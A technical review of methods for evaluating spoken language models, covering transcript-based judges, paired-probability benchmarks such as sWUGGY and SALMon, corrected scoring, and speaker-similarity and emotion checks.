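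The way they chose the models probably improved the perplexity too. For each version, they saved five checkpoints and kept the one with the lowest transcript perplexity on a separate set of recordings. Selecting by a measure tends to improve that measure more than the quality it stands for, so the final comparison needs a measure that wasn't used in the selection.

### Comparing transcripts for meaning

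Park and colleagues argue for better ways of scoring transcripts, not for abandoning them. Their argument starts from a difficulty with scoring speech directly. A speech model has to divide the probability of a sentence among all the ways of saying it, whether faster or slower, higher or lower, with a pause or without. Any one recording gets only a small share of that probability, and the share depends on much besides the words. Transcription turns all those versions into the same text. This is useful for judging whether a continuation makes sense, since a lively reading and a dull one should then score the same.

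One of the two measures is the cosine similarity between text embeddings of the generated continuation's transcript and the real continuation's. A generated continuation scores higher if it stays on the same subject as the real one, even when the wording is different.

For the other, Gemini 2.0 Flash first transcribes the generated speech and the real speech, each together with its prompt. It then compares the two texts for fluency, coherence, logic and interest, with instructions not to penalise a text for stopping mid-sentence. It chooses one of five verdicts, from "significantly better" for one text to "significantly better" for the other. It judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, because language models can favour whichever text comes first.

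The results below are for seven-second continuations. Spirit LM Expressive is a model with additional tokens for pitch and style.

| | Log-perplexity | Similarity to real continuation | Wins against real speech | Naturalness (listeners) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSLM | 6.28 | 0.17 | 1.4% | 2.23 |
| TWIST-1.3B | 7.25 | 0.18 | 3.6% | 3.09 |
| TWIST-7B | 6.54 | 0.20 | 15.5% | 3.24 |
| Spirit LM Expressive | 6.17 | 0.19 | 7.7% | 3.00 |
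| SpeechSSM-2B | 5.76 | 0.23 | 7.9% | 3.87 |
| SpeechSSM-9B | 5.60 | 0.23 | 13.5% | 3.94 |
| Real speech | 5.63 | 1.00 | 50.0% | 4.02 |

The judged comparisons separate systems that have similar naturalness ratings. SpeechSSM-9B is within 0.08 points of real speech for naturalness, but real speech wins most of the comparisons between their transcripts. The two SpeechSSM models have overlapping margins of error for naturalness, but the larger one wins nearly twice as often. Embedding similarity is less informative here, because all the models score between 0.17 and 0.23, and real speech scores 1.00 only because its text is compared with itself.

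In the four-minute test, the judge preferred the larger SpeechSSM's transcript to the smaller one's 75% of the time. But listeners who were told to ignore content rated the smaller model's first minute as more natural, scoring it 4.12 against 3.86 for the larger model's. An evaluator with only the transcripts would miss that the smaller model sounded better. The same problem arises in the short test, where TWIST-7B wins the most comparisons of any model in the table, but listeners rated its naturalness 0.7 points below SpeechSSM-9B's.

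Transcript judges also make mistakes. In Park and colleagues' printed example, text A is a passage from a novel about a garden walk, and text B is GSLM's continuation, which includes the line "Palmer to Austin and two boys". The judge rated B slightly better and credited it with the garden imagery, which is in A. Either the judge mixed up the labels, or the printed response belongs to a prompt that gave the two texts in the opposite order. Anyone setting up such a judge should check a sample of its explanations against its verdicts.

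Scores from Kando and colleagues' judge, GPT-4.1-mini, correlated with listeners' meaningfulness ratings at 0.323, which is low but much higher than the correlations for perplexity and VERT. For one of the two synthesizers, the setting the judge scored highest used 120-millisecond tokens. Asked to choose the more meaningful recording in a pair, listeners preferred a setting with ordinary 20-millisecond tokens over it 62% of the time and one with 80-millisecond tokens 67% of the time. The test had only 20 prompts, with six raters per pair, but both differences were statistically significant. Longer tokens tended to make resynthesized speech less intelligible, so listeners may have marked down words that they struggled to make out but that the recogniser had transcribed cleanly.

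Transcript measures can also disagree with one another. Higuchi and colleagues compared their largest audiobook-trained speech model with a text model trained on transcripts of the same recordings. The text model had the lower perplexity, 173 against 189, but a language model that rated each continuation from 1 to 5 scored the speech model higher, 3.05 against 2.87. They suggest that the ratings favour coherence between neighbouring words, which the speech model may preserve better. They also caution that the perplexities aren't strictly comparable, because only the speech model's output had to pass through a recogniser.

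### What recognisers drop

The transcript, which has so far stood for the words spoken, is often a tidied version of them. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that recognisers are often designed to omit hesitations, repetitions and false starts to make the transcript easier to read. Many commercial services let the user keep them, but the setting does not work perfectly.

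In *InterView-C* (2026), a collection of German interviews conducted through virtual-reality avatars, annotators corrected the automatic transcripts of 54 recordings by hand. The corrected versions contain 1,432 filled pauses, the German equivalents of "uh" and "um", and the annotators had to add about four in five of them. Before calculating its main word error rate, the project removes filled pauses, broken-off words and laughter tags from both the corrected transcript and the recogniser's output. That is fair when only some recognisers try to transcribe them, but a recogniser can then miss every "um" without raising its error rate.

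Speakers use these small sounds to show hesitation, to hold their turn, or to signal that they are listening. *ASR-Style Transcript Normalization Removes Useful Pragmatic Signal for Dialogue Act Classification* (2026) examines the effect of removing them from transcripts of telephone calls, meetings and call-centre conversations. Classifiers had to label what each utterance does in the conversation, and cleaning up the transcripts removed clues that they could use. This loss occurs even when every remaining word is transcribed correctly.

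When a recogniser tidies a transcript, it can hide both faults and strengths in generated speech. A model that hesitates in the middle of every phrase can end up with the same transcript as one that speaks smoothly. If the recogniser keeps the hesitations, a text model trained mostly on edited prose is likely to assign them low probability, so the more lifelike conversational model may get the worse perplexity.

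What a transcript leaves out depends partly on what transcribers choose to write down. Transcribers for *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a project covering more than 1,600 languages, were asked to write exactly what was said, including disfluencies, and to mark laughter with a special tag. A recogniser trained on transcripts like these can learn to output the same marks. Evaluators of conversational models would benefit from using one and counting the fillers and laughs before any clean-up step deletes them. However, the tag doesn't distinguish a warm laugh from a mechanical one.

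Park and colleagues found that long silences and non-speech vocal sounds can also be missing from a transcript, as GSLM's noise was. Transcripts can hide babble too, because a word recogniser can output only words and may transcribe nonsense syllables as the most similar real ones. To check below the level of words, Chou and colleagues run a phone recogniser on the continuations, count short sequences of phones, and measure how far their frequencies are from those in real speech. This would expose a model whose words look acceptable but whose phone sequences are unlike English.

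### When the words are identical

Even a perfect transcript, with every "um" in place, omits how the words sounded. Maimon, Roth and Adi (2024) tested this in *Salmon* with a benchmark, SALMon, in which each item pairs a natural recording with one that has the same words but something wrong in the sound. One of their baselines transcribed both recordings with Whisper and used a text model, Llama 2, to pick the more probable transcript. Guessing would be right half the time.

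| What is wrong in the second recording | Recogniser plus text model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion changes partway through | 53.5% | 97.2% |
| Speaker changes | 52.2% | 91.5% |
| Speaker's gender changes | 52.0% | 98.6% |
| Background changes to another sound of the same kind | 50.0% | 83.1% |
| Background changes to a random sound | 50.5% | 88.7% |
| Room acoustics change | 53.2% | 94.4% |
| Emotion does not suit the words | 50.5% | 93.3% |
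| Background does not suit the words | 51.5% | 95.8% |

The human figures are rough because they come from 20 items per task with at least three annotators each, but the gap is far too large for that to matter. The annotators were asked only which recording was more likely, with no hint about what to listen for.

The text model was bound to fail this test because the recordings contained identical words. A sudden change of voice or room might still have caused recognition errors that revealed which recording was faulty, but any such effect raised the scores by no more than 3.5 points above chance. The same combination of recogniser and text model did handle words competently, scoring 77.0% on a test of telling real words from invented ones, higher than five of the eight speech language models that Maimon and colleagues evaluated.

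## Testing the model's own probabilities on paired recordings

A recogniser followed by a text model can't distinguish SALMon's recordings because the text model receives only the words. A speech language model assigns a probability to each speech token, so it can be tested without transcripts, listeners or generated audio. The evaluator converts a natural recording and a spoiled version of it to tokens, then computes the probability of each sequence under the model. The model gets one point if the natural version is more probable and half a point for a tie. Its score is the percentage of available points it earns, so guessing gives 50%.

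Evaluations usually compare the mean log-probability per token, which is the mean negative log-likelihood with its sign reversed. They use the mean because the two recordings often have different numbers of tokens, and every extra token lowers the total. Suppose one recording has 100 tokens with an average log-probability of −2.0 and another has 110 tokens with an average of −1.9. The totals are −200 and −209, so the shorter recording scores higher only because it has fewer tokens, even though the longer one is easier to predict per token.

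The formula that Maimon and colleagues print for SALMon averages raw token probabilities instead of their logarithms, which can change which recording scores higher. If three tokens of a natural recording have probabilities of 0.5 each, and three tokens of a spoiled one have 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001, the raw averages are 0.50 and 0.60, so the spoiled recording scores higher. The average logarithms are −0.69 and −2.37, so the natural recording scores higher, because the logarithm heavily penalises the token with probability 0.001. The printed formula is probably a slip, because Hsu and colleagues average logarithms and got exactly the published scores for the smallest TWIST model on all six of SALMon's consistency tasks.

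### Words, grammar and pauses

The oldest of these tests still in regular use come from the ZeroSpeech 2021 challenge. sWUGGY pairs a real word, like "brick", with an invented one that follows English sound patterns, like "blick". A model that assigns "brick" a higher probability has learned something about which words exist. sBLIMP pairs a grammatical sentence with a minimally different ungrammatical one, like "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks".

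Published sWUGGY scores come in two versions, and papers do not always specify which one they use. TWIST-1.3B scores 81.0% in Maimon and colleagues' table but 72.7% in Park and colleagues' table, probably because the higher figure counts only words from the training vocabulary. Scores differ greatly between words inside and outside that vocabulary. With the tokenizer described in *PAST* (2025), the score was 71.8% on words inside it and 57.5% on words outside it.

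Training data can shift the score for a similar reason. Flow-SLM (Chou, Zhou and Livescu, 2025) predicts semantic tokens and then generates continuous vectors for the acoustic detail. When the researchers added 20,000 hours of non-audiobook speech to the training data, sBLIMP rose slightly, from 60.0% to 60.9%, but sWUGGY fell from 69.8% to 65.7%. They point out that half of sWUGGY's vocabulary comes from LibriSpeech's training recordings, so a model trained only on audiobooks may have an advantage.

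Their experiments also show why paired tests are more informative than the average loss on ordinary speech. In one comparison, two versions of the model predicted the same semantic tokens, but one received earlier speech as tokens and the other as continuous vectors. The vectors lowered the loss from 3.44 to 2.28, but they also lowered the sWUGGY score from 69.3% to 63.7% and the sBLIMP score from 55.7% to 52.4%. Sound changes little from one frame to the next, and the researchers believe the model used that continuity to guess the next token without learning much about words. Training the vector version to predict four tokens ahead reversed most of the drop on sWUGGY and raised sBLIMP above 55.7%.

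Such tests have helped researchers track progress in learning language from sound. Higuchi and colleagues note that speech language models have needed up to 10,000 times as much training data as text models to reach comparable linguistic performance. They report that GSLM2 narrows this gap about a hundredfold on sWUGGY, sBLIMP and a test of whether a story's ending fits its topic.

ProsAudit applies the same method to prosody by checking whether a model gives higher probability to speech with natural pauses. A speaker might naturally pause after "when the rain stopped" but not between "the" and "rain". Both versions contain the same words, so a transcript can't distinguish them either. A low score could come from the tokenizer. If the tokenizer deletes repeated tokens, as GSLM's does, the tokens given to the language model still show where a silence falls but not how long it lasts.

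### Why a larger token vocabulary can lower the score

SpeechSSM-2B scored 55.8% on sWUGGY, barely above chance, while TWIST-1.3B scored 72.7%. But SpeechSSM-2B did better on sBLIMP, with 60.9% against 57.0%, and listeners had rated its speech as much more natural. One large difference between the models is the number of distinct tokens they use, 32,000 for SpeechSSM and 500 for TWIST.

A speech model always has to divide a word's probability among the ways of saying it, and Park and colleagues argue that a larger vocabulary divides it more finely. With a few hundred tokens, a fast "brick" and a slow, breathy "brick" may turn into nearly the same sequence. With 32,000, they may share hardly any tokens. The test compares one recording of a word with one recording of a non-word, so its result mixes two quantities:

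$$\ln\frac{p(\text{recording A})}{p(\text{recording B})} = \ln\frac{p(\text{word})}{p(\text{non-word})} + \ln\frac{p(\text{rendition A}\mid\text{word})}{p(\text{rendition B}\mid\text{non-word})}.$$

Here $p(\text{word})$ is the total probability of all token sequences that say the word. sWUGGY is meant to measure the first term. The second term depends on whether each recording is a common or unusual way of saying its word, and it varies more when the tokens distinguish more ways of saying the same word.

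In an invented example, a model gives the real word "brick" a total probability of 0.010 and the non-word "blick" 0.002. With coarse tokens, each has one token sequence, and the model passes the test. With finer tokens, "brick" has three possible sequences, with probabilities of 0.0060, 0.0035 and 0.0005, and "blick" has two, with probabilities of 0.0015 and 0.0005. If the test compares the least likely "brick" with the more likely "blick", the non-word gets three times the probability and the model fails, although it is no worse at distinguishing English words from non-words.

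Other experiments also gave the best scores with modest vocabularies. *A Variational Framework for Improving Naturalness in Generative Spoken Language Models* got its best sWUGGY score with 200 tokens among the HuBERT vocabularies it tested. With the tokenizer in *LAST* (2024), 500 tokens worked best and 1,000 did worse than 100, although its developers suspect that many of the 1,000 were redundant. The result in *PhonoVoxtLM* (2026) most closely matches the problem with SpeechSSM, because increasing the vocabulary from 1,000 to 2,000 HuBERT tokens reduced the errors in synthesized speech but lowered sWUGGY.

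A larger vocabulary can help, however, when each token covers more time. In *Sylber* (2024), whose tokens are about as long as a syllable, larger vocabularies raised sWUGGY, and a model with 20,000 tokens beat GSLM. *Exploring the Effect of Segmentation and Vocabulary Size on Speech Tokenization* (2025) compares models on "yonder" and the invented "zonder". A model with 128 tokens of 20 milliseconds each got the pair right. With 80-millisecond tokens, a vocabulary of 128 failed and one of 16,384 succeeded. A longer stretch of sound can contain many more combinations of speech sounds, so the tokenizer needs more tokens to keep them apart. Extra tokens do harm when they encode differences that don't help tell words apart.

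sWUGGY is therefore a poor basis for choosing between models with different tokenizers. When *PAST*'s developers trained identical language models on different tokenizers, scores on known words ranged from 55.1% to 71.8%. For models with several tokens per frame, they counted only the first, which carries most of the phonetic information. The test is safer for comparing checkpoints of one model, since the tokenizer stays the same. Even then it can point the wrong way. According to Park and colleagues, Moshi's developers found that sWUGGY and sBLIMP worsened after noise augmentation and instruction tuning, although the model became better to use.

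### How SALMon spoils a recording

SALMon extends the method from words to other properties of the sound. Six of its eight tasks test consistency, meaning whether a property stays the same throughout a recording. In these tasks, the natural and spoiled versions have the same words and are identical until the property changes partway through the spoiled one.

For the emotion task, Maimon and colleagues took recordings of the same sentence spoken in a happy, sad or whispered style. The natural version is one unaltered recording. The spoiled version joins the first part of that recording to the last part of another, so a happy sentence might end in a whisper. The speaker task does the same with different people reading the same sentence, drawn from 105 speakers. The gender task is an easier variant that always switches between a man and a woman. The researchers first aligned each recording with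 its transcript to avoid cutting through a word.

The two background tasks need only one reader. The researchers mixed one sound, such as a siren, into the whole natural recording. In the spoiled recording, they switched to a second sound partway through. In one task the second sound can be any from the collection, and in the harder task it is another of the same kind, such as a different siren. The room task uses impulse responses, which record how a place echoes a very short sound. Applying one to a studio recording with little echo makes it sound as if the person had spoken in that place. The spoiled version changes rooms halfway through.

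A splice can leave a small click or a jump in pitch as well as the intended change. In the speaker and emotion tasks, the natural recording has no splice, so a model could get some answers right by detecting the splice rather than the change in speaker or emotion. A fairer control would also splice the natural version, joining two recordings by the same speaker in the same style.

The other two tasks test alignment, or whether the sound suits the words. GPT-4 wrote sentences that someone would say in a happy or sad mood, or on hearing a particular noise, and a commercial text-to-speech system read them aloud. The emotion task pairs a happy and a sad reading of the same sentence. In the background task, "I love the smooth sound of a piano" comes with piano music in one version and might come with construction noise in the other. Nothing changes partway through these recordings, and each sound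 may be ordinary on its own, so the model has to relate the sound to the meaning of the words.

### Scores in 2024 and since

The table compares the best score on each task in Maimon and colleagues' original 2024 test with two 2025 models' scores from the January 2026 version of Hsu and colleagues' paper. All the scores use probabilities averaged over the whole recording.

| What the model has to prefer | Best of eight models, 2024 | Flow-SLM-1B-ext | Llama-Mimi-1.3B | People |
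|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same emotion throughout | 73.5% | 64.5% | 79.5% | 97.2% |
| Same speaker | 83.0% | 76.0% | 83.5% | 91.5% |
| Same gender | 88.5% | 80.5% | 85.0% | 98.6% |
| Same background (other is of the same kind) | 57.0% | 69.5% | 73.0% | 83.1% |
| Same background (other is random) | 66.0% | 64.5% | 73.0% | 88.7% |
| Same room | 62.5% | 73.5% | 91.5% | 94.4% |
| Emotion that suits the words | 55.5% | 57.5% | 53.0% | 93.3% |
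| Background that suits the words | 59.5% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 95.8% |

In 2024, the models did fairly well on changes of voice but poorly on changes of background or room. Size made little difference, since TWIST scored 69.5% on speaker consistency with 350 million parameters and 71.0% with 7 billion. Maimon and colleagues suggest that HuBERT tokens are poorly suited to background noise, and that the models had trained mostly on audiobooks and podcasts, which contain little of it. Llama-Mimi, which uses codec tokens and trained on more varied recordings, improves most on room acoustics, where it comes close to human performance.

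pGSLM, which predicts separate streams of sound units, durations and pitch, has the best 2024 scores for speaker (83.0%) and gender (88.5%). Hsu and colleagues got only 74.0% and 69.0% for the same model when they merged the streams into one sequence and counted every token equally. The gap is probably due to a difference in how the two evaluations combined the streams. A SALMon score for a model with several streams is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports how they were combined.

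A related problem with Flow-SLM is that the part that generates its continuous vectors, which carry the acoustic detail, does not provide an explicit probability. Chou and colleagues could therefore score only the semantic tokens, and they caution that SALMon may not fully reflect what their model can do. Flow-SLM still averages 71.6% on the consistency tasks, well above TWIST's 62.5% at a similar size. A change of voice can affect the semantic predictions because they depend on the vectors of the preceding speech.

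Better acoustic scores can accompany worse content. In *Llama-Mimi*, Sugiura, Kurita and colleagues (2025) trained a second version of their model that gave semantic tokens 100 times as much weight. On SALMon, speaker consistency fell from 85.0% to 71.5% and room consistency from 92.0% to 74.0%. sBLIMP rose only from 54.3% to 55.4%, but a language model's rating of the words in the continuations rose from 3.01 to 3.87 out of 10. An evaluator who tracked only SALMon would have rejected a change that improved the content.

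Alignment has hardly improved. A model can detect that a voice has changed from happy to sad without showing any ability to tell which voice suits bad news. The scores come in steps of half a point, which suggests about 200 pairs per task. With that many pairs, a model that guesses should score between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time. A few results are slightly higher, including 60.0% for the smallest Flow-SLM on emotion, so some models may do a little better than guessing. People score more than 93% on both tasks.

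The same arithmetic limits comparisons between successive checkpoints. If a new checkpoint gets 12 pairs right that the old one got wrong, but gets 8 wrong that the old one got right, the score rises by two points. A split of 12 to 8 could easily be chance. Evaluators can check this if they keep the result for each pair as well as the total.

### A brief spike in a long average

Hsu and colleagues argue that the standard score is the wrong one for sound. They plotted Llama-Mimi's loss at each moment of SALMon's recordings. When the voice, emotion or setting changed, the loss jumped, then soon returned to about the level for the natural recording. The model detected the change, but after a few frames the new voice was no longer unexpected. Averaging the loss over the whole recording dilutes that brief jump with several seconds of tokens unrelated to the change.

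Suppose a recording lasts six seconds and has 75 frames, and a new voice starts after frame 38. For each of the first six frames of the new voice, about half a second, the model's log-probability is 3 nats lower than it would otherwise be. (A nat is the unit of a natural logarithm, and a drop of 3 nats makes a frame about 20 times less probable.) These large drops total 18 nats, but averaged over all 75 frames they come to only 0.24 nats per frame.

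Other differences between the recordings can easily outweigh that. If the second speaker has a clearer voice, the remaining 31 frames might each be 0.6 nats easier to predict than the original ending. The total difference of 18.6 nats makes the spoiled recording slightly more probable, so the invented model fails the pair even though it reacted strongly at exactly the right moment.

Text is less prone to this problem because the evidence that a sentence makes sense is often spread over a long stretch. Hsu and colleagues criticize averaging over the whole sequence as a way to measure acoustic consistency, but in the revised version of their paper they accept that it probably remains the best choice for meaning.

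### Localising and normalising

They propose two corrections. Let $x_1,\dots,x_T$ be the recording's tokens, with $x_k$ the first token after the change. The standard, or global, score is the negative log-likelihood averaged over all $T$ tokens.

The localised score uses the same probabilities but averages only the $\delta$ tokens in the half-second after the change:

$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{localised}} = -\frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{t=k}^{k+\delta-1}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

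The half-second is fixed, so the number of tokens it contains, $\delta$, depends on the tokenizer. For Llama-Mimi, which uses 50 tokens a second, $\delta$ is 25. In the invented example, the localised score would be the full 3 nats per frame instead of 0.24.

Normalising deals with endings that are easy or hard to predict whatever came before them. It compares each token's probability after the whole recording so far with its probability when the model has received only the part after the change:

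$$\mathrm{NLL}_{\text{normalised}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=k}^{k+N-1}\ln\frac{p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})}{p(x_t\mid x_k,\dots,x_{t-1})}.$$

For the ordinary normalised score, $N$ covers the rest of the recording. Setting $N=\delta$ applies both corrections. A negative value means the opening made the ending easier to predict, as it should if the two belong together.

Suppose a happy opening can be followed by a happy ending or a whispered one. The happy ending has an average loss of 4.0 nats by itself and 3.5 after the opening. The whispered ending has 3.0 by itself and 3.2 after the opening. Normalisation subtracts the first loss from the second, so the happy ending scores 3.5 − 4.0 = −0.5 and the whispered ending scores 3.2 − 3.0 = 0.2. The happy ending has the better score because the opening made it easier to predict and made the whispered ending harder to predict. Without normalisation,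 the whispered ending would have the better score, because whispering is easier to predict by itself.

Both corrections require the evaluator to know where the change occurs, which is easy in SALMon because its creators made the splices. A third variant, the windowed score, slides a half-second window along the recording and keeps the highest average loss. It can also be used on the alignment tasks, which have no change point, but no model scored above 61% on them with it.

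### Agreement with listeners

Hsu and colleagues compared each score with listeners' ratings of continuations to find out which one best reflects the speech that models produce. The table gives the Pearson correlations from January 2026 and Llama-Mimi's average over the six consistency tasks under each score. The last column is from the revised paper and explained below.

| Score | Llama-Mimi's average | Correlation with listeners | Rank agreement within tasks |
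|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 80.9% | 0.64 | 0.444 |
| Localised | 92.1% | 0.70 | 0.400 |
| Normalised | 90.3% | 0.80 | 0.480 |
| Both corrections | 90.1% | 0.65 | 0.277 |

The normalised score looks much better than the global score here, but combining the two corrections gains almost nothing. When the researchers revised the paper, they recalculated the correlations as 0.62 for the global score, 0.72 for the localised score and 0.73 for the normalised score, which removed most of the normalised score's lead over the localised one.

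The paper does not say what the points in these correlations are, but using one point for each of seven models on each of six tasks, 42 in all, reproduces the revised figures. (The seven exclude TASTE, a model whose voice comes largely from a speaker vector added when its tokens are turned into sound.) These points are far from independent, partly because two of the seven models are versions of Flow-SLM that differ mainly in training data. The correlation also mixes differences between models with differences between tasks. Listeners give every model low ratings on backgrounds, so a measure can raise its correlation by giving low scores to the background tasks, even if it can't tell which model handles backgrounds best.

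Evaluators usually want to rank models on a single task. The last column of the table measures how well each score does this, using the average Kendall correlation, which is based on how many pairs of models the score and the listeners put in the same order. The global score's 0.444 means it agrees with listeners on about 72% of pairs, and the normalised score's 0.480 means about 74%. Seven models make 21 pairs, or 126 over six tasks, so the difference is only two or three pairs. The localised score does worse than the global one, and applying both corrections together gives agreement on only about 64% of pairs. The windowed score does slightly better than any of these, at 0.502.

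The case for normalising is therefore weaker than the January correlations suggested, though the spike is well documented. For a new model, it makes sense to report both the normalised score and the global score, since the global score allows comparison with earlier papers. If the two differ greatly, it is worth plotting the loss around the change.

### Closing a gap without changing the model

According to the January paper, the best model closes 83% of the gap to people on SALMon when its score is normalised. Llama-Mimi averaged 80.92% with the global score and 90.33% with the normalised one, while people averaged 92.2%. The gap therefore shrank by 9.4 points, from about 11.3 to 1.9. The model and recordings were the same for both scores, so the improvement came entirely from the change in scoring.

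This finding about measurement is legitimate, because a model that reacts to nearly every change of voice should have that reflected in its score. But the size of the remaining gap depends on which correction the evaluator picks. Localising alone gives Llama-Mimi 92.1%, which would close nearly the whole gap. On speaker consistency, its two corrected scores, 95.5% and 96.5%, are both above the human score of 91.5%.

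The comparison with people is also uneven, because the corrected scores use the exact location of the change, while people had no hint about what to listen for. People would presumably do better too if they were told where and what to listen for. And the human average comes from only 120 pairs, so a gap of 1.9 points is too small to interpret.

A high score does not guarantee that the model can produce consistent speech. In the January results, pGSLM scored the recording with a consistent gender higher in 88.0% of pairs after normalisation, yet listeners gave its continuations only 2.38 out of 5 for matching the gender of the prompt. The main cause lies outside the language model, since even when Hsu and colleagues resynthesized natural recordings, the HuBERT-based systems usually preserved the pronunciation but lost the speaker and background.

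The tokens can still contain enough traces of a voice for a model to detect a change. In Spirit LM Expressive, which has separate tokens for pitch and style, the HuBERT tokens contributed 9.6 of the 18.8 points by which the model beat chance, slightly more than the pitch tokens. Localising the score left that contribution unchanged, which Hsu and colleagues take as a sign that some of the evidence is spread along the whole recording. A model can use such evidence when it scores a finished recording, but when it generates speech, it has to choose each token before the later ones exist, and a synthesizer with one fixed voice will discard any information about the speaker in the tokens.

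## Checking that a continuation keeps the prompt's voice, emotion and setting

With corrected scoring, Llama-Mimi rated SALMon's natural recordings above the alternatives almost as often as people did. But listeners gave its own continuations of the benchmark's prompts an average of only 3.29 out of 5 for keeping the voice, emotion and setting.

Part of the reason is that a paired test only compares the probabilities of two endings. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.02 to the next token of the natural recording and 0.001 to the next token of the spoiled one. The right token is 20 times as probable, but 97.9% of the probability lies on other tokens, and the test doesn't check whether those suit the speaker. The test also supplies real speech up to each token. During generation, the model continues from its own output, so a slight drift in the voice becomes part of the context for everything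 after it. To catch this, and any loss in the synthesizer, an evaluator has to score the generated audio.

### Speaker similarity

The most common check is the cosine similarity between a speaker embedding of the prompt and one of the continuation. The embeddings usually come from a speaker-verification network, which is trained to classify whether two recordings are of the same person.

The resulting number means little without reference values. Park and colleagues and Chou and colleagues both scored seven-second continuations of three-second LibriSpeech prompts, but with different embedding networks:

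| | Park and colleagues | Chou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Real continuation | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| TWIST-1.3B | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Spirit LM Expressive | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| SpeechSSM-2B | 0.79 | – |
| Flow-SLM-1B-ext | – | 0.45 |

Flow-SLM's 0.45 is a much better result than Spirit LM's 0.45 in the other column. TWIST's synthesizer receives no information about the prompt's voice, so its score is roughly what an unrelated voice would get. On a scale from TWIST's score to that of real speech, SpeechSSM gets about 88% of the way and Flow-SLM about 63%. This comparison is rough because Chou and colleagues included harder recordings. A results table should have a row for the real continuation and one for a different speaker.

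The score also saturates. All six versions of SpeechSSM that Park and colleagues tested scored 0.79, although their naturalness ratings ranged from 3.74 to 3.94 and their transcripts won between 4.0% and 13.5% of comparisons with real speech. SpeechSSM's language model produces tokens with little speaker information, and a separate synthesizer, which all six versions share, copies the voice from the first three seconds of the prompt. The score therefore mostly measures a component that did not change. For checkpoints of such a model, speaker similarity can be used to check that nothing has broken, but not to tell which checkpoint is better.

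### What else moves the similarity score

In *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis*, Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues (2025) tested seven speaker-embedding networks on 42 English speakers. They used the equal error rate, which measures how well similarity scores separate two groups of recordings. The evaluator sets a score threshold that misclassifies the same percentage of each group, and that percentage is the equal error rate. A rate of 0% means the scores separate the groups perfectly, and 50% means they can't separate them at all.

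Two random groups of recordings by the same person gave a rate of about 50%, as they should. When the researchers separated that person's short recordings from the long ones, the rate fell to between 30% and 39%, so the networks were partly responding to length. Adding moderate white noise to one group lowered the rate to between 15% and 38%. A simple filter that changed the balance of high and low frequencies lowered one network's rate to 1%, which means that network treated filtered and unfiltered recordings of one person as if they came from different people.

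These effects matter for continuations because a three-second prompt and a seven-second continuation differ in length, and a codec may remove hiss or dull the high frequencies without changing who seems to be speaking. Carbonneau and colleagues recommend matching durations, measuring the noise in both sets of recordings, and adjusting the frequency balance of the generated speech to match the real speech. That adjustment brought the rates back to between 44% and 50%. Comparing the continuation with the resynthesized prompt also helps.

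Length probably also explains why Park and colleagues' score for real speech rose from 0.84 in the short test to 0.92 in the four-minute test, where the prompts were longer too. SpeechSSM's score rose from 0.79 to 0.85 with no change to the model. Comparing successive clips of equal length with the prompt is a better way to look for voice drift over several minutes than computing one embedding for the whole recording.

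A similarity score covers only some of what makes a voice recognisable. Carbonneau and colleagues tried to predict measured features of the speech from the embeddings. Their predictions were good for average pitch and voice quality but poor for speaking rate, the length of sounds, and variation in pitch and loudness. A continuation could therefore have the right timbre but the wrong rhythm and still score well.

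U3D, a separate measure of rhythm, sorts short stretches of speech into a few groups that roughly correspond to types such as vowels, stops and silences. It records how long each stretch lasts, then measures how far the distribution of durations in the generated speech is from that in the real speech. The average distance was 2.15 between two sets of recordings by the same person and 18.40 between people with nearly the same speaking rate. U3D needs enough speech to estimate a distribution, so it suits long continuations better than seven-second ones.

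Developers also train on speaker similarity. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) describes a text-to-speech system trained with a reward for high cosine similarity between the embeddings of the generated and reference speech. A model trained this way may learn to score well on one embedding network, so the evaluation should use a different one.

### Classifying the emotion

Researchers can use a classifier instead of a similarity score to test whether a continuation keeps the prompt's emotion. *Spirit LM* (2024) introduced a benchmark with spoken prompts from two collections of acted speech, Expresso and EmoV. Actors read the same sentences in different styles, so the wording does not reveal the style. The benchmark groups these styles as positive (happy or amused), negative (sad or angry) and neutral. The model continues each prompt, a classifier labels the continuation, and the model gets a point if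 the label matches the prompt's.

When Spirit LM Expressive continued spoken prompts in speech, it matched the prompt's sentiment 54% of the time. The base version, which lacks the pitch and style tokens, scored 33%, which is chance for three classes. A chain of speech recogniser, text model and text-to-speech system, which loses the tone when it transcribes the prompt, also scored 33%. When Spirit LM Expressive continued the spoken prompts in writing, it scored only 36%, so it could carry on a happy tone without choosing noticeably happier words.

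The test probably favours this model. Its developers trained the classifier on other recordings from the two collections that supplied the prompts, and they used Expresso to train the synthesizer and to build the pitch and style tokens. The model therefore expresses happiness much as the classifier's training recordings do. Another model might sound happy to listeners in a way the classifier doesn't recognise. Before using such a classifier on a new model, an evaluator should have a few people label some of that model's output and compare their labels with the classifier's.

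A popular alternative is the cosine similarity between emotion embeddings of the reference and the generated speech. *The False Resonance* (2026) calls this the de facto standard for expressive speech but concludes that it is fundamentally unreliable, because acoustic properties unrelated to emotion bias the embeddings and the scores agree poorly with listeners' judgments.

### Comparing a continuation with a good and a bad ending

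Hsu and colleagues use the opening and both endings, natural and spoiled, of each SALMon consistency item to avoid interpreting a cosine similarity by itself.

1. Choose an embedding network for each property. Embed the opening and both endings of every item, and count how often the natural ending is closer to the opening. Keep the network that does this most often, provided it beats people on the same task.
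2. Give the opening to the speech language model and let it generate its own continuation.
3. Embed the continuation and both recorded endings. The continuation is correct if it is closer to the natural ending than to the spoiled one. The model's score is the percentage of correct continuations, and guessing gives 50%.

Suppose the opening is a woman speaking in a large hall, and in the spoiled ending she is in a small room. The continuation has a cosine similarity of 0.58 with the natural ending and 0.41 with the spoiled one, so it counts as correct. But if the opening and the natural ending have a similarity of 0.85, the continuation is still far from a real match.

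The comparison has an advantage over plain speaker similarity because, if the codec muffles the continuation, both cosines should fall and their order may well stay the same.

Among eight candidate networks, the best for each property picked the natural ending in 86.5% to 100% of items. TitaNet, a speaker-recognition network, was best for voice, gender and emotion, but scored only 58.5% on the harder background task. Networks trained to recognise everyday sounds were best for backgrounds and rooms.

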